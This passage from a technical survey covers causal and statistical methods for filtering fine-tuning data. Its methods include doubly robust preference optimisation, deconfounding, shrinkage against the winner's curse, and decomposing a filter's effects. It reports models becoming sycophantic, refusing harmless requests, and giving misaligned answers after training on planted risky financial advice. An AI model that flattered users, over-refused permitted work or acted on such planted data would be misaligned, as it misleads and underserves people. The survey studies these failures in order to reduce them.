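|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 64 | 46 | 18 |

"Doubly robust" means that either part can be wrong as long as the other is right. This property doesn't help when both are wrong, which is likely if the company never recorded an important confounder.

### Causal preference optimisation

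Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, build these ideas into fine-tuning. Their data consists of texts, each with a number for one reader's response. Let g(x) be the average response if everyone in the population read text x. The value of a language model f is the average of g over the texts it writes:

V(f) = E[g(X)], with X written by f

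Training aims to find the f with the highest value. Imitating highly rated texts from a log could fail because readers choose what they read. People who use hate speech, for instance, are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly. The method therefore uses data from experiments or crowdsourcing platforms that assign texts to readers at random.

The texts in such an experiment come from a known distribution P_R. If P_f is the probability that the model writes a given text, importance weighting estimates the model's value from n responses Yᵢ:

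V̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ [P_f(Xᵢ)/P_R(Xᵢ)] Yᵢ

A text that the model would write twice as often as it occurs in the experiment gets double weight in the estimate. Causal preference optimisation (CPO) adjusts the model's parameters to raise this estimate. It can't learn about kinds of text that the experiment never included, so the positivity condition applies here too.

The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds an outcome model ĝ that predicts the response to any text. A fixed language model with distribution P₀ writes m further texts X̃ⱼ, and ĝ predicts how readers would respond to them:

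V̂_DR(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ [P_f(Xᵢ)/P_R(Xᵢ)] (Yᵢ − ĝ(Xᵢ)) + (1/m) Σⱼ [P_f(X̃ⱼ)/P₀(X̃ⱼ)] ĝ(X̃ⱼ)

Lin and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased if either P_R or ĝ is correct. In a randomised experiment P_R is known, so a developer could fit ĝ to a large confounded log without biasing the estimate. If m is much larger than n and ĝ predicts reasonably well, the estimate is also less noisy than the one from importance weighting alone. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues found it better to estimate P_R with a fine-tuned language model, so the guarantee applies only approximately there.

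They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model, on two datasets. One contains social media comments that annotators marked as hateful or not. The other contains short arguments about the Hong Kong protests, with readers' answers on a 0–100 scale about how far the United States should support Hong Kong. This table gives the estimated value of each trained model, where higher is better:

| Training | Hate speech | Hong Kong |
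|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the texts | 0.219 | 24.5 |
| Outcome model only | 0.244 | 22.3 |
| CPO | 0.230 | 26.0 |
| DR-CPO | 0.245 | 25.2 |

These values come from the DR-CPO formula itself, which may favour the methods that optimise it. In the main test, GPT-4 compared pairs of texts for 2,000 prompts. DR-CPO significantly beat ordinary fine-tuning and the outcome model on hate speech, and CPO significantly beat both on the Hong Kong data. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement between humans was only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody measured how the new texts changed readers' opinions.

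To test confounding, they trained the outcome model on Hong Kong data with every response negated, so that 60 became −60, and left the randomised data intact. Training with the outcome model alone gave significantly worse results than before, while DR-CPO did slightly better, and they don't explain why. This is good evidence that the randomised data protects against a bad outcome model. Real confounding would usually distort only some responses, so the test is weaker evidence of how much a typical log would help.

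### Turning weights into a filter

CPO keeps every text in the training data and gives each one a weight that depends on its outcome and on P_f/P_R, which changes as the model learns. A developer who wants a smaller dataset has to fix the weights at some point, then either draw texts at random in proportion to their weights or delete those below a threshold. Drawing in proportion preserves the weighting on average, while a threshold removes texts just below it along with those far below.

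The choice of when to fix the weights also matters. Lin and colleagues start from a model already fine-tuned on the experiment's texts, so P_f/P_R is close to 1 at first. A filter built at that point would rank the texts almost entirely by their outcomes.

An early attempt to resample training data by propensity had mixed results. In 2022, *FAST* studied models that write headlines of a requested length. An article's length and wording partly predicted its headline's length, so the models sometimes based the length on the article instead of the request. Before resampling, a classifier could predict the length category from the article with 80% accuracy on the training set. Afterwards, its accuracy was 52%, close to chance.

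But removing the correlation hardly changed the models. The share of headlines with the requested length rose from 78.0% to 79.0%. On a second task, writing sentences for reviews of scientific papers, compliance fell from 76.5% to 71.2%, with a wide margin of error. The researchers attribute these results to duplicated examples and errors in the estimated propensities. Using a model to generate the missing combinations and discarding the incorrect ones worked better, raising compliance to 82.5% on headlines and 87.1% on reviews.

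### Subtracting known confounders

Without a randomised experiment, a developer can try to remove the confounders' contribution from each outcome before training. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* first shows what happens without this correction. On Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, answers posted on Mondays score higher than those posted on Fridays. Questions and page views follow the same pattern, so the likely cause is heavier traffic early in the week.

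The paper's author added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained models on the result. The phrase can't have affected the scores, because readers never saw it. A model trained to imitate the answers used the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its own, close to the one in seven expected from the data. A model trained with DPO to prefer higher-scoring answers used it in 21.2%, so preference training had amplified a pattern unrelated to quality.

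Logs still contain useful information. The news site Upworthy ran randomised tests of alternative headlines, and keeping one headline from each test simulates an ordinary log. The area under the ROC curve measures how well a model separates better headlines from worse ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.82 when trained on the full tests and 0.74 when trained on the simulated log. The simulated log had about 26% as many headlines as the full tests, so confounding may explain only part of the gap.

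Validation on the log also led to a poor choice of regularisation strength. Regularisation penalises large parameter values to discourage a model from fitting accidental patterns. A strength of 18,000 best predicted held-out clicks in the log, but 50,000 worked best on the randomised tests. At 50,000, the model's predictions followed the monthly ups and downs of the site's traffic less closely. A developer who checks a filter against held-out data from the same log could make the same mistake.

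The proposed correction, DeconfoundLM, assumes that the outcome is a sum:

y = g(text, other features) + h(confounders) + noise

The paper estimates h with an instrumental variable, a variable that shifts the confounder and affects the outcome only through it. It then subtracts the estimate from y and trains a reward model on the remainder. In the example of warm replies, subtracting each topic's average would leave both styles with an average of zero, so the reward would no longer favour warmth.

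Real data can't show whether the correction works, because nobody knows the true h. A change of month at Upworthy might also mean a change of editors, who do affect the headlines' quality. The author therefore simulated scores for sports headlines, with positive sentiment standing in for quality:

score = sentiment + 0.1 × popularity + noise

Popularity was highest for East Coast teams. In an "entangled" version, it also fell by 10.5 for each unit of sentiment, as if bad news drew crowds. One more unit of sentiment then changed the score by 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, so the raw score gave almost no sign that sentiment was good. The table shows the average sentiment of 3,000 generated headlines and how many named an East Coast team:

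| Reward | Sentiment | East Coast | Sentiment, entangled | East Coast, entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.88 | 466 | 0.88 | 466 |
| Raw score | 0.73 | 1,190 | 0.49 | 1,119 |
| Raw score, with popularity as an input | 0.82 | 499 | 0.52 | 808 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.84 | 531 | 0.85 | 490 |

The untrained model scored 0.45, so training on the raw score helped very little in the entangled case, while DeconfoundLM came close to the ideal. A later workshop version reports an objective score over 16% higher than those of competing methods under entangled confounding. But the simulation satisfies the method's assumptions, since popularity is recorded and its contribution is a separate term in the sum. The method can't subtract the effect of a confounder that isn't recorded in the log.

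### Combining logs with a small experiment

A small randomised experiment can deal with unrecorded confounders. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study how to compare language models when users choose which one to use. Frauen and colleagues point out that a similar problem arises when a company sends harder questions to its larger model, which makes that model look worse than it is.

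Jin and Syrgkanis assign models to some users at random and estimate r(x, m), the average rating of output m in context x, from those users alone. They then run each model a on stored contexts and average the ratings its outputs would receive:

value of model a in context x = E[r(x, M)], with M written by a

They prove that the experiment and the reruns together are enough to determine this value. Adding the log can only make the estimate more precise, and no single way of using it was best in all their tests on summarisation and coding. The proof covers only single exchanges, because in a longer conversation the user's unrecorded traits can also influence what the model writes.

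A developer choosing training data could use r(x, m) to score reply m to prompt x. This would rank the replies by their effect on readers without relying on the confounded log.

### Separating warmth from the rest of the text

Randomly assigning readers to texts makes g(x) the effect of the whole text, but it doesn't show which part of the text caused that effect. If readers rate password replies more highly, warm replies will still get a higher average rating in a crowdsourced experiment, because warm replies are more often about passwords.

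Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, call the result of such a comparison the natural effect. The isolated effect compares texts that have the attribute with texts that don't, while everything else about the text follows the same distribution in both groups. If a is the attribute and c is the rest of the text, then:

τ = E[Y(a = 1, c) − Y(a = 0, c)], with c drawn from one distribution P*

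Calculating this requires a description of the rest of the text, such as counts of words from certain categories or an embedding, the list of numbers with which a language model represents a text. Any such description leaves something out. They adapt a bound on the resulting bias:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ² is the mean squared error in predicting the outcome, and ν² is the mean squared weight. C_Y is the developer's assumption about how much the omitted features would help to predict the outcome, and C_D is the developer's assumption about how much they would help to improve the weights.

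A more detailed description usually lowers σ but raises ν, because it makes the attribute easier to predict and pushes the propensities towards 0 and 1. With propensities of 0.8 and 0.2, ν is √(1/0.8 + 1/0.2) = 2.5. With 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 10. The robustness value, |τ̂|/(σν), is the size C_Y × C_D must reach before the true effect could have the opposite sign. If the estimated effect of warmth is 5 points and σ is 20, the robustness value is 0.10 with the first pair of propensities and about 0.025 with the second. To judge whether such a value is large, the developer can leave out a feature known to matter and see how much explanatory power is lost.

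They tested the approach on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial had measured the true difference in effect. They tried many descriptions of the posts, and every 95% confidence interval contained both the true effect and zero. Several estimates were close to the truth, but without the trial's results, a researcher couldn't have been confident that either drug worked better. The effect of a reply's tone on satisfaction may well be smaller than the difference between two drugs.

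### When the adjustment contains the treatment

An embedding of a warm reply captures its warmth as well as its topic. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) shows that this can make the adjustment fail. If the embedding reveals whether a reply is warm, every estimated propensity is close to 0 or 1, and no warm reply has a comparable plain one. This can happen even when both styles are common on every topic.

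They prove a limit on how many texts remain usable. Let R be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve in predicting the treatment from the representation. Then the share of texts with a propensity between α and 1 − α is at most R/α. For example, if a classifier can tell warm replies from plain ones with only 1% error, at most 10% of replies can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

They mask the words that define the treatment before learning the representation. With the sentiment words masked, "I loved this book" and "I hated this movie" differ only in the product. In simulations based on Amazon reviews, a standard method that learned from the full text gave only 2.2% of reviews a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. With masking and a penalty for extreme propensities, the figure was at least 96% for yes-or-no outcomes. Under strong confounding, a plain comparison overestimated the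 effect by 23 percentage points, and the masked method overestimated it by 10.

The correction can change a practical conclusion. In complaints to a US financial regulator, hedged wording was associated with a chance of a timely response that was 3.3 percentage points lower. The masked estimate was −0.6 points, with a confidence interval from −3.5 to 2.3.

Masking suits treatments that a word list can define. Warmth and flattery are harder to mask because either can run through a whole reply. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) proposes removing treatment information from the embedding itself. This might remove too much, since topic also helps to predict warmth and the adjustment needs topic information. Neubrander and colleagues tried LEACE, a general method of this kind that erases everything that linearly predicts the treatment, and the estimates went back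 to those of the plain comparison.

If only a low share of held-out texts have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, the representation may contain the treatment. To check whether it is missing a confounder, Zhang and Cai predict both the treatment and the outcome from the representation and test whether the two sets of errors are related. If they are, a confounder is probably missing, but unrelated errors don't prove that the representation is complete.

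### Good for readers, bad for training

Even a perfect estimate of how much a reply helps its reader would not show what a model learns from training on that reply. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the instructions for making replies warmer were to reassure users and validate their feelings while keeping every factual detail unchanged. A reader could get the same facts in a kinder form, yet training for warmth made the models less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users or agree with them.

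A reader rates one reply to one prompt, but training on that reply can lead the model to use the same tone when a user is mistaken and needs correcting. CPO partly addresses this by estimating the value of what the trained model would write. But it estimates that value only by the outcome measured in the experiment, and a user may rate a reply highly for agreeing with a false belief.

A developer can still use reader outcomes, like in-context scores, to sort replies into clusters for randomised fine-tuning runs. Those runs would show whether training on the replies readers prefer also makes the model more helpful, or only more flattering.

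## Turning noisy estimates into a decision about what to keep

An example's score can come from experiments on random subsets, from gradients or from readers' ratings. Every score contains some error, but the developer still has to decide which examples go into the next training run. Here, an example's benefit means its effect on the behaviour score, with the sign reversed if the behaviour is unwanted. An example that increases flattery therefore has a negative benefit.

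### Dropping, keeping and weighting

The simplest rule drops every example with a negative estimated benefit. It treats dropping a helpful example and keeping a harmful one as equally bad mistakes. A developer who can put a cost on each mistake should drop an example when:

P(harmful) > C_drop / (C_drop + C_keep)

Here C_drop is the damage done by dropping a helpful example, and C_keep is the damage done by keeping a harmful one. If C_keep is four times C_drop, the developer should drop any example with more than a 20% chance of being harmful. If C_drop is four times C_keep, the cut-off is 80%.

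Another rule keeps a fixed fraction, such as the top 10%. This works when the pool is much larger than the training budget, because most examples won't fit anyway and losing a good one does little harm. But a company with only 50,000 examples would lose 45,000 of them, including many that teach skills the behaviour score doesn't measure.

Weighting makes each mistake smaller, because a misjudged example loses only part of its influence. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later generation of OLMo models, reports that repeating the top 5% of documents and filling the remaining space with single copies gave better results than an ordinary quality filter, which uses each document once or not at all. However, those scores rated quality rather than causal effect. When Luo and colleagues doubled the weight of examples selected by influence functions, they did no better than when they doubled the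 weight of random ones, so weighting can't make up for poor scores.

### Why the best scores are overstated

Suppose the true benefits have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 3. Errors this large are plausible. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise often dominated the estimated effects of single examples in small image classifiers.

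If the errors are unrelated to the true benefits, the variances add, so the estimates have a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16. In a normal distribution, the top 10% lie 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the 10% of examples with the highest estimates have an average estimated benefit of 1.755 × 3.16, or about 5.5.

To find their true benefit, let x be an example's estimate and t its true benefit. The best prediction of t is x times the covariance of t and x, divided by the variance of x. The covariance is just the variance of t, because the error is unrelated to t. With s for the standard deviation of the true benefits and e for that of the errors:

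E[t | x] = s²/(s² + e²) × x = 1/(1 + 9) × x = x/10

The true average benefit is therefore about 0.55, and nine-tenths of the apparent benefit is noise. Selection still helps, since random examples would average 0, but selecting with perfect estimates would have averaged 1.755. About 28% of the selected examples are harmful. Dropping every example with a negative estimate would also work poorly, because about 40% of all estimates have the wrong sign.

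Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

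### Shrinkage

Multiplying each estimate by the shrinkage factor, s²/(s² + e²), gives a realistic forecast. In one of Hu and Tang's tests with 16 questions, the measured advantage of the winning rewrites was off by 5.0 points on average before shrinkage and by at most 0.6 points afterwards.

A developer can estimate the shrinkage factor by splitting the training runs in half and scoring every example separately in each half. The correlation r between the two sets of scores is the factor for scores from one half. For the average of the two scores, the factor is 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.1 gives a factor of 0.18.

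When all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change their order, but it can change where to put the cut-off. If the average true benefit is μ, the developer should shrink estimates towards μ instead of zero, and Hu and Tang show that the expected benefit is then positive only when:

x > −μe²/s²

The cut-off in our example is 1.8 if the average example is slightly harmful (μ = −0.2) and −1.8 if it is slightly helpful (μ = 0.2). In the second case, the developer should keep many examples that look harmful. In Hu and Tang's full runs, a version of this rule did not beat accepting any apparent improvement, so shrinkage may improve the forecast more than the selection.

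Unequal noise does change the order. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a study of Pennsylvania schools in which six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected by chance. Small schools have noisier averages, so they are overrepresented at both ends of a ranking. Small clusters of training examples will be too. If two clusters both have an estimate of 4, with errors of 1 and 3, their shrunken estimates are 2 and 0.4.

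Shrinkage corrects only for random error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example with unlimited randomised data in which a model with high overall accuracy recommends a treatment that has no effect. The model is wrong about a kind of case that is rare in its data, and choosing the treatment with the best prediction leads to those cases. A filter can fail in the same way, because scores fitted to random halves of a dataset may be accurate for other random halves but wrong for a dataset with every apology removed. Splitting the runs into two groups won't reveal this error, because both groups share it.

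### False-discovery control and grouping

A developer who worries most about dropping good data can require strong evidence against each example. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts m examples by p-value, from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which:

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ qk/m

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags the k examples with the smallest p-values and keeps the expected share of false alarms among them below a chosen limit q, at least when the tests are independent. The knockoffs used with the average marginal effect also limit the expected share of false alarms.

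With 50,000 examples and the noise above, the procedure at q = 10% would usually flag nothing, even though half the examples are harmful. A strict threshold is useful when a few examples have large effects, as with deliberately poisoned data, but it does not remove a habit the model learns from many examples that each have a small effect.

Grouping examples reduces the noise itself. Suppose the developer sorts them into 500 clusters of 100, and a quarter of the variance in true benefit lies between clusters. The clusters' true averages then have a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 100 independent errors reduces the noise from 3 to 0.3, so the shrinkage factor rises to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74.

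| What the developer selects | Shrinkage factor | Estimated benefit of the top 10% | True benefit of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single examples | 0.10 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| Clusters of 100 | 0.74 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Selecting clusters gives a better training set than selecting individual examples as long as differences between clusters account for more than about 16% of the variance, although every chosen cluster includes some harmful examples. Applied to clusters, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would flag about 120 of the 500, split evenly between helpful and harmful. But averaging does not remove errors that a whole cluster shares, such as those caused by a judge's dislike of long replies.

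### Redundant examples

Ranking examples one at a time ignores what they have in common. Suppose 6,000 of the company's 50,000 examples teach a model to admit uncertainty in nearly the same words, and each has a high average marginal effect. Keeping the top 5,000 could fill the whole training set with this one lesson. If the scores are leave-one-out effects instead, each of the 6,000 scores about zero, and keeping only clear benefits could drop them all. A maximum number of examples from each cluster prevents the first outcome, and a minimum prevents the second.

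Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, show that this problem remains even when every individual effect is exact. They study linear regression, where a data point's leverage h measures how strongly it pulls the fitted line towards itself. If the data contains c copies of a point, then:

effect of removing all c copies / effect of removing one = c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

With h = 0.2, removing four copies has 16 times the effect of removing one. The effects of different points can also cancel out. In one example, removing the two points with the largest individual effects changes the prediction less than removing only one of them.

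A partial solution is to remove the example scored as most harmful, retrain, rescore the rest, and repeat. Hu and colleagues found that this had a larger effect on average than removing the same number of examples from a single ranking, both in regression and in a small neural network that classified handwritten digits.

Removing examples in rounds can still go wrong in the first round. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives an example with five points in which point A has the largest effect on its own but is not in the most influential set of three. A procedure that removes A first cannot find that set unless it later restores A. A developer could reduce this risk by also rescoring removed examples and restoring any that now look helpful.

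Rescoring after every removal would take far too long for a language model. Removing 5,000 examples in five rounds of 1,000 is more realistic, but if a fine-tuning run takes one hour, the metagradient scoring alone would take 15 to 25 hours.

A filter can remove the most obvious source of a habit from real fine-tuning data and still leave examples that sustain it. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data, with responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model picked up a habit of doubting that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts for which a response mentioned a date had almost no effect, but replacing the responses to those prompts with OLMo's original ones removed the habit. The researchers suspect that related behaviour in the other responses sustains the habit when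 the prompts are dropped, though they don't know which features matter.

### A filter also changes the mix of topics

A filter rarely removes the same share of every topic. *Organize the Web* (2025) measured how much this matters for two popular quality filters. FineWeb-Edu favours educational pages, while DCLM-fasttext favours pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. The researchers sorted web pages by topic and by format (such as tutorial or comment section). They built training sets that matched each filter's mix of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each category.

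For models with a billion parameters, copying FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats achieved 84% of its average gain on nine tests, while copying DCLM-fasttext's mix achieved only 35% of its gain. Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit could therefore have come from changing how much text of each topic and format the model trained on, without judging individual pages. Topics alone do not account for it, since copying FineWeb-Edu's topic mix without its formats achieved 29% of its gain.

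To separate the choice of individual examples from the change in topic mix, a developer can use the four training sets of Han and colleagues, who published the method in October 2026 as Counterfactual Gate-Support Decomposition. All four sets have the same number of tokens:

| Training set | Examples drawn from | Topic mix |
|---|---|---|
| D₀₀ | All examples | Original |
| D₁₀ | Examples that passed the filter | Original |
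| D₀₁ | All examples | The filter's |
| D₁₁ | Examples that passed the filter | The filter's |

The topic labels must come from the text before filtering. If they depended on the filter's verdict, the change in topics would be partly defined by the filter itself. With Y(D) as the score of a model trained on D, the three terms are:

E = Y(D₁₀) − Y(D₀₀)

S = Y(D₀₁) − Y(D₀₀)

I = Y(D₁₁) − Y(D₁₀) − Y(D₀₁) + Y(D₀₀)

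E is the effect of choosing passed examples within each topic, S is the effect of changing the topic mix, and I is the interaction between them. The three terms always add up to the filter's total effect, Y(D₁₁) − Y(D₀₀).

Suppose the four models flatter on 30%, 27%, 25% and 21% of prompts, in the order of the table. Then E is −3 points, S is −5 and I is −1. The developer could get over half of the 9-point fall by changing only the topic mix.

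### When the four sets cannot be built

D₁₀ needs enough passed examples on every topic to match the original mix. Let B be the token budget, T the number of tokens in the whole pool, and e_c the share of topic c's tokens that pass the filter. The design requires:

B/T ≤ the smallest e_c

For example, a pool might contain 500,000 tokens about passwords, of which 80% pass, and 500,000 about disputed charges, of which 20% pass. D₁₀ must be half about disputed charges, but only 100,000 such tokens pass, so the budget can't exceed 200,000 tokens.

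The examples must also fit the budget. Han and colleagues never exceed a topic's quota, and they allow a total shortfall of at most 0.5%. If a topic has a quota of 100 tokens and every example on it is 60 tokens long, one example leaves 40 tokens unused and two exceed the quota. Two examples would fill a quota of 120 exactly but fall too far short of 130, so a small change in the budget can determine whether the design is possible. Even when a suitable combination exists, the program that assembles the sets may fail to find it.

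If no examples on some topic pass the filter, positivity fails and D₁₀ is impossible at any budget. Han and colleagues then add a fourth term, X, for the effect of removing such topics and redistributing their tokens proportionally among the remaining ones. E, S and I cover only the remaining topics, so leaving out X would hide the filter's most drastic effect.

### Retrieval and mathematics results

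Han and colleagues tested two filters on a retrieval task, which was to match Korean shopping queries to product categories. One filter checked each example's category and translation, and the other kept examples that the model generating them had rated at least 75% confident. To measure noise, the researchers replaced each filter's verdicts with random ones 200 times and took the value that 95% of the resulting effects stayed within. This table gives each effect in held-out queries, with that noise limit in brackets:

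| Filter and language pair | E (selection within topics) | S (topic mix) | I (interaction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, Korean–English | +29.7 (14.0) | −0.0 (6.0) | −0.5 (7.0) |
| Checks, Korean–Japanese | +5.6 (5.0) | −0.2 (2.0) | −0.2 (3.0) |
| Confidence, Korean–English | +27.3 (14.0) | +0.1 (6.0) | −2.7 (8.1) |

Selection within topics was the only component clearly above the noise, and only for Korean–English. The Japanese result barely passed the noise limit, which is uncertain by about one query either way. The values of S were small, but the experiment could have missed an effect of a few queries from the topic mix. These results also depend on how finely the developer divides the topics. With 16 topics instead of 8, E fell by about 6 queries.

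A filter for generated mathematics problems gave no estimate. It passed no problems from two of the four types, derivatives and rational calculations, which made the ordinary design undefined. The extended design was possible only at certain budgets between 48.0% and 49.5% of the pool. It didn't work at the planned budget of 1,989 tokens, but it did with 50 fewer. The researchers chose not to train any models because each set would have contained only about 49 problems.

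These experiments concern retrieval and mathematics, so they don't show how a filter changes a model's behavior. The mix of topics could matter much more for flattery. A filter that removes flattering replies might also remove most conversations with upset customers, and the model might then flatter less simply because it has learned less about comforting people.

### Side effects on people and behaviour

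Filters that target harmful text can also remove text about particular groups of people. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. They grouped people by gender and by whether they had Western or post-colonial origins. The table gives the percentage of mentions removed by four of the filters:

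| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of obscene words | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed women at higher rates than men, although for one classifier the difference was tiny. The two quality filters removed men at higher rates and were poor at removing harmful text. The Reddit-based filter cut 45% of all sentences but left 69% of those that the other filters had flagged. The study covers only people the researchers could match to a Wikidata entry, and it trained no models, so the effect on a model's treatment of these groups is unknown.

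Filters that target efficiency can change behaviour too. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10% of a pool of about 300,000 examples, choosing the examples during training. They compared random selection with rules that favoured examples the model predicted badly (high loss), examples with high quality ratings, or a wide spread of subjects. A fifth rule used quality ratings or a similar score but penalised any change in the mix of styles, such as the share of long answers or refusals. All figures are percentages except the task score:

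| Selection rule | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Sycophantic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| High loss | 70.8 | 76.9 | 11.3 | 28.5 |
| High quality | 71.6 | 85.1 | 14.4 | 26.8 |
| Diverse subjects | 69.4 | 82.3 | 10.4 | 25.4 |
| Quality with style penalty | 71.4 | 81.9 | 10.5 | 25.2 |

Models trained on the high-loss and high-quality selections had similar task scores but differed by 8 points in how often they refused harmful requests. The kinds of replies in each selection may explain this difference. Long answers were 1.68 times as common in the high-quality selection as in the pool, and refusals were 1.47 times as common. In the high-loss selection, replies that agreed with the user's premise were 1.31 times as common as in the pool.

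These results come from one model and three seeds, and the size of the shifts is uncertain. Zeng and colleagues combine all the behavioural changes into one score, measured in units of the variation between seeds. The high-loss rule scores 0.42. If that unit is right, the shifts are smaller than ordinary differences between training runs, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that they are large. A developer should still check for such shifts, because a filter for one behaviour could easily change another.

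### A checklist for testing a filter

1. Give every model the same training budget in tokens. If the filter prefers short replies, matching the number of examples would give the filtered model less training.
2. Include a random-removal baseline, deleting random examples until the same number of tokens is gone. Add a second baseline that copies the filter's topic mix but chooses examples at random within each topic.
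3. Train several models per condition, using the same seeds for each. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, five models per condition can reliably detect a difference of about 3.5 points, and 20 can detect about 1.8.
4. Measure behaviour on fresh prompts that played no part in scoring examples or choosing the cut-off. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 fresh questions removed the average overstatement, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, so use many more.
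5. Test general capabilities, such as knowledge and coding, along with related behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests. Correct for the number of tests, for example with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.
6. Write down the cut-off, the main outcome and the smallest worthwhile improvement before training the models.

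## What happened when models were retrained on filtered data

The most direct test of a selection method is to delete the examples it picks, retrain the model and measure its behaviour. Several research groups have done this. Some of the methods they tested estimate a treatment effect, while others only assess an example's text or the model's internal representation of it.

### Scoring examples without estimating an effect

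Rosser and Lee used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score each training example from −5 to 5 for each habit they studied. Their prompt told it to ignore the topic and look for patterns in the response that could indirectly encourage the habit, such as accepting a false premise without question. They refined the prompt on 100 documents, treating the ratings of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, as correct. Both the scores and the ratings used to check them are therefore models' guesses about another model's training.

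A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. To build theirs, Rosser and Lee had a larger OLMo model write responses that strongly showed a habit and responses that strongly avoided it. They then fitted a logistic regression to tell the two kinds apart from their activations. This gives a direction w, scaled to length 1, and the score of training example x is:

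s(x) = w · (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the example's average activation and μ is the average over the training set.

The vector w is a concept direction, meaning a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. Researchers can also find one by subtracting the average activations of neutral responses from those of flattering ones. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compare two ways of using a concept direction v to score a prompt x with training response y. The vector filter is v · a(x, y), where a is the activation. The projection difference also takes account of y′, the response that the model would already give:

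v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

If the training response measures 5 along the flattery direction and the model's own response measures 4.5, the vector filter gives 5 and the projection difference gives 0.5. The projection difference is more informative about training, because a model learns little from an example if it already responds in the same way. It takes longer to calculate, though, because the model has to write a response to every prompt.

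None of these scores compares a model trained with the example to one trained without it. Kowal and colleagues' own method, also called Concept Influence, comes closer to this comparison. It keeps the influence function formula but changes the outcome f from the log-probability of a particular reply to the activation along v on a test prompt. This change is meant to keep examples from scoring highly merely because they share words with the chosen reply.

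The projection difference is a rough approximation to Concept Influence, derived by ignoring the curvature of the loss and assuming that a change in the parameters has the same effect on the activations for every text. Even Concept Influence only estimates an effect on an activation, so a developer still has to check that behaviour changes too.

### Planted bad data

Before filtering real data, Rosser and Lee checked that their methods could find harmful examples at all. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method chose 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to delete. After retraining, GPT-4o judged 100 answers to each of eight questions:

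| Method of choosing | Bad examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0% |

The activation-shift method measures how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on each training example and compares this with the change on prompts that bring out the behaviour.

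With about 800 answers per model, the gap between EK-FAC and random deletion is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The activation-shift method deleted slightly fewer bad examples than EK-FAC, but the model retrained on its filtered data gave half as many misaligned answers. This may be because some bad examples matter much more than others, although differences between training runs could also explain part of the gap.

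The test suits a judge very well, for three reasons that don't apply when a developer filters real data: risky financial advice is easy to recognize, all the bad examples came from one source, and each method could delete exactly as many examples as there were bad ones.

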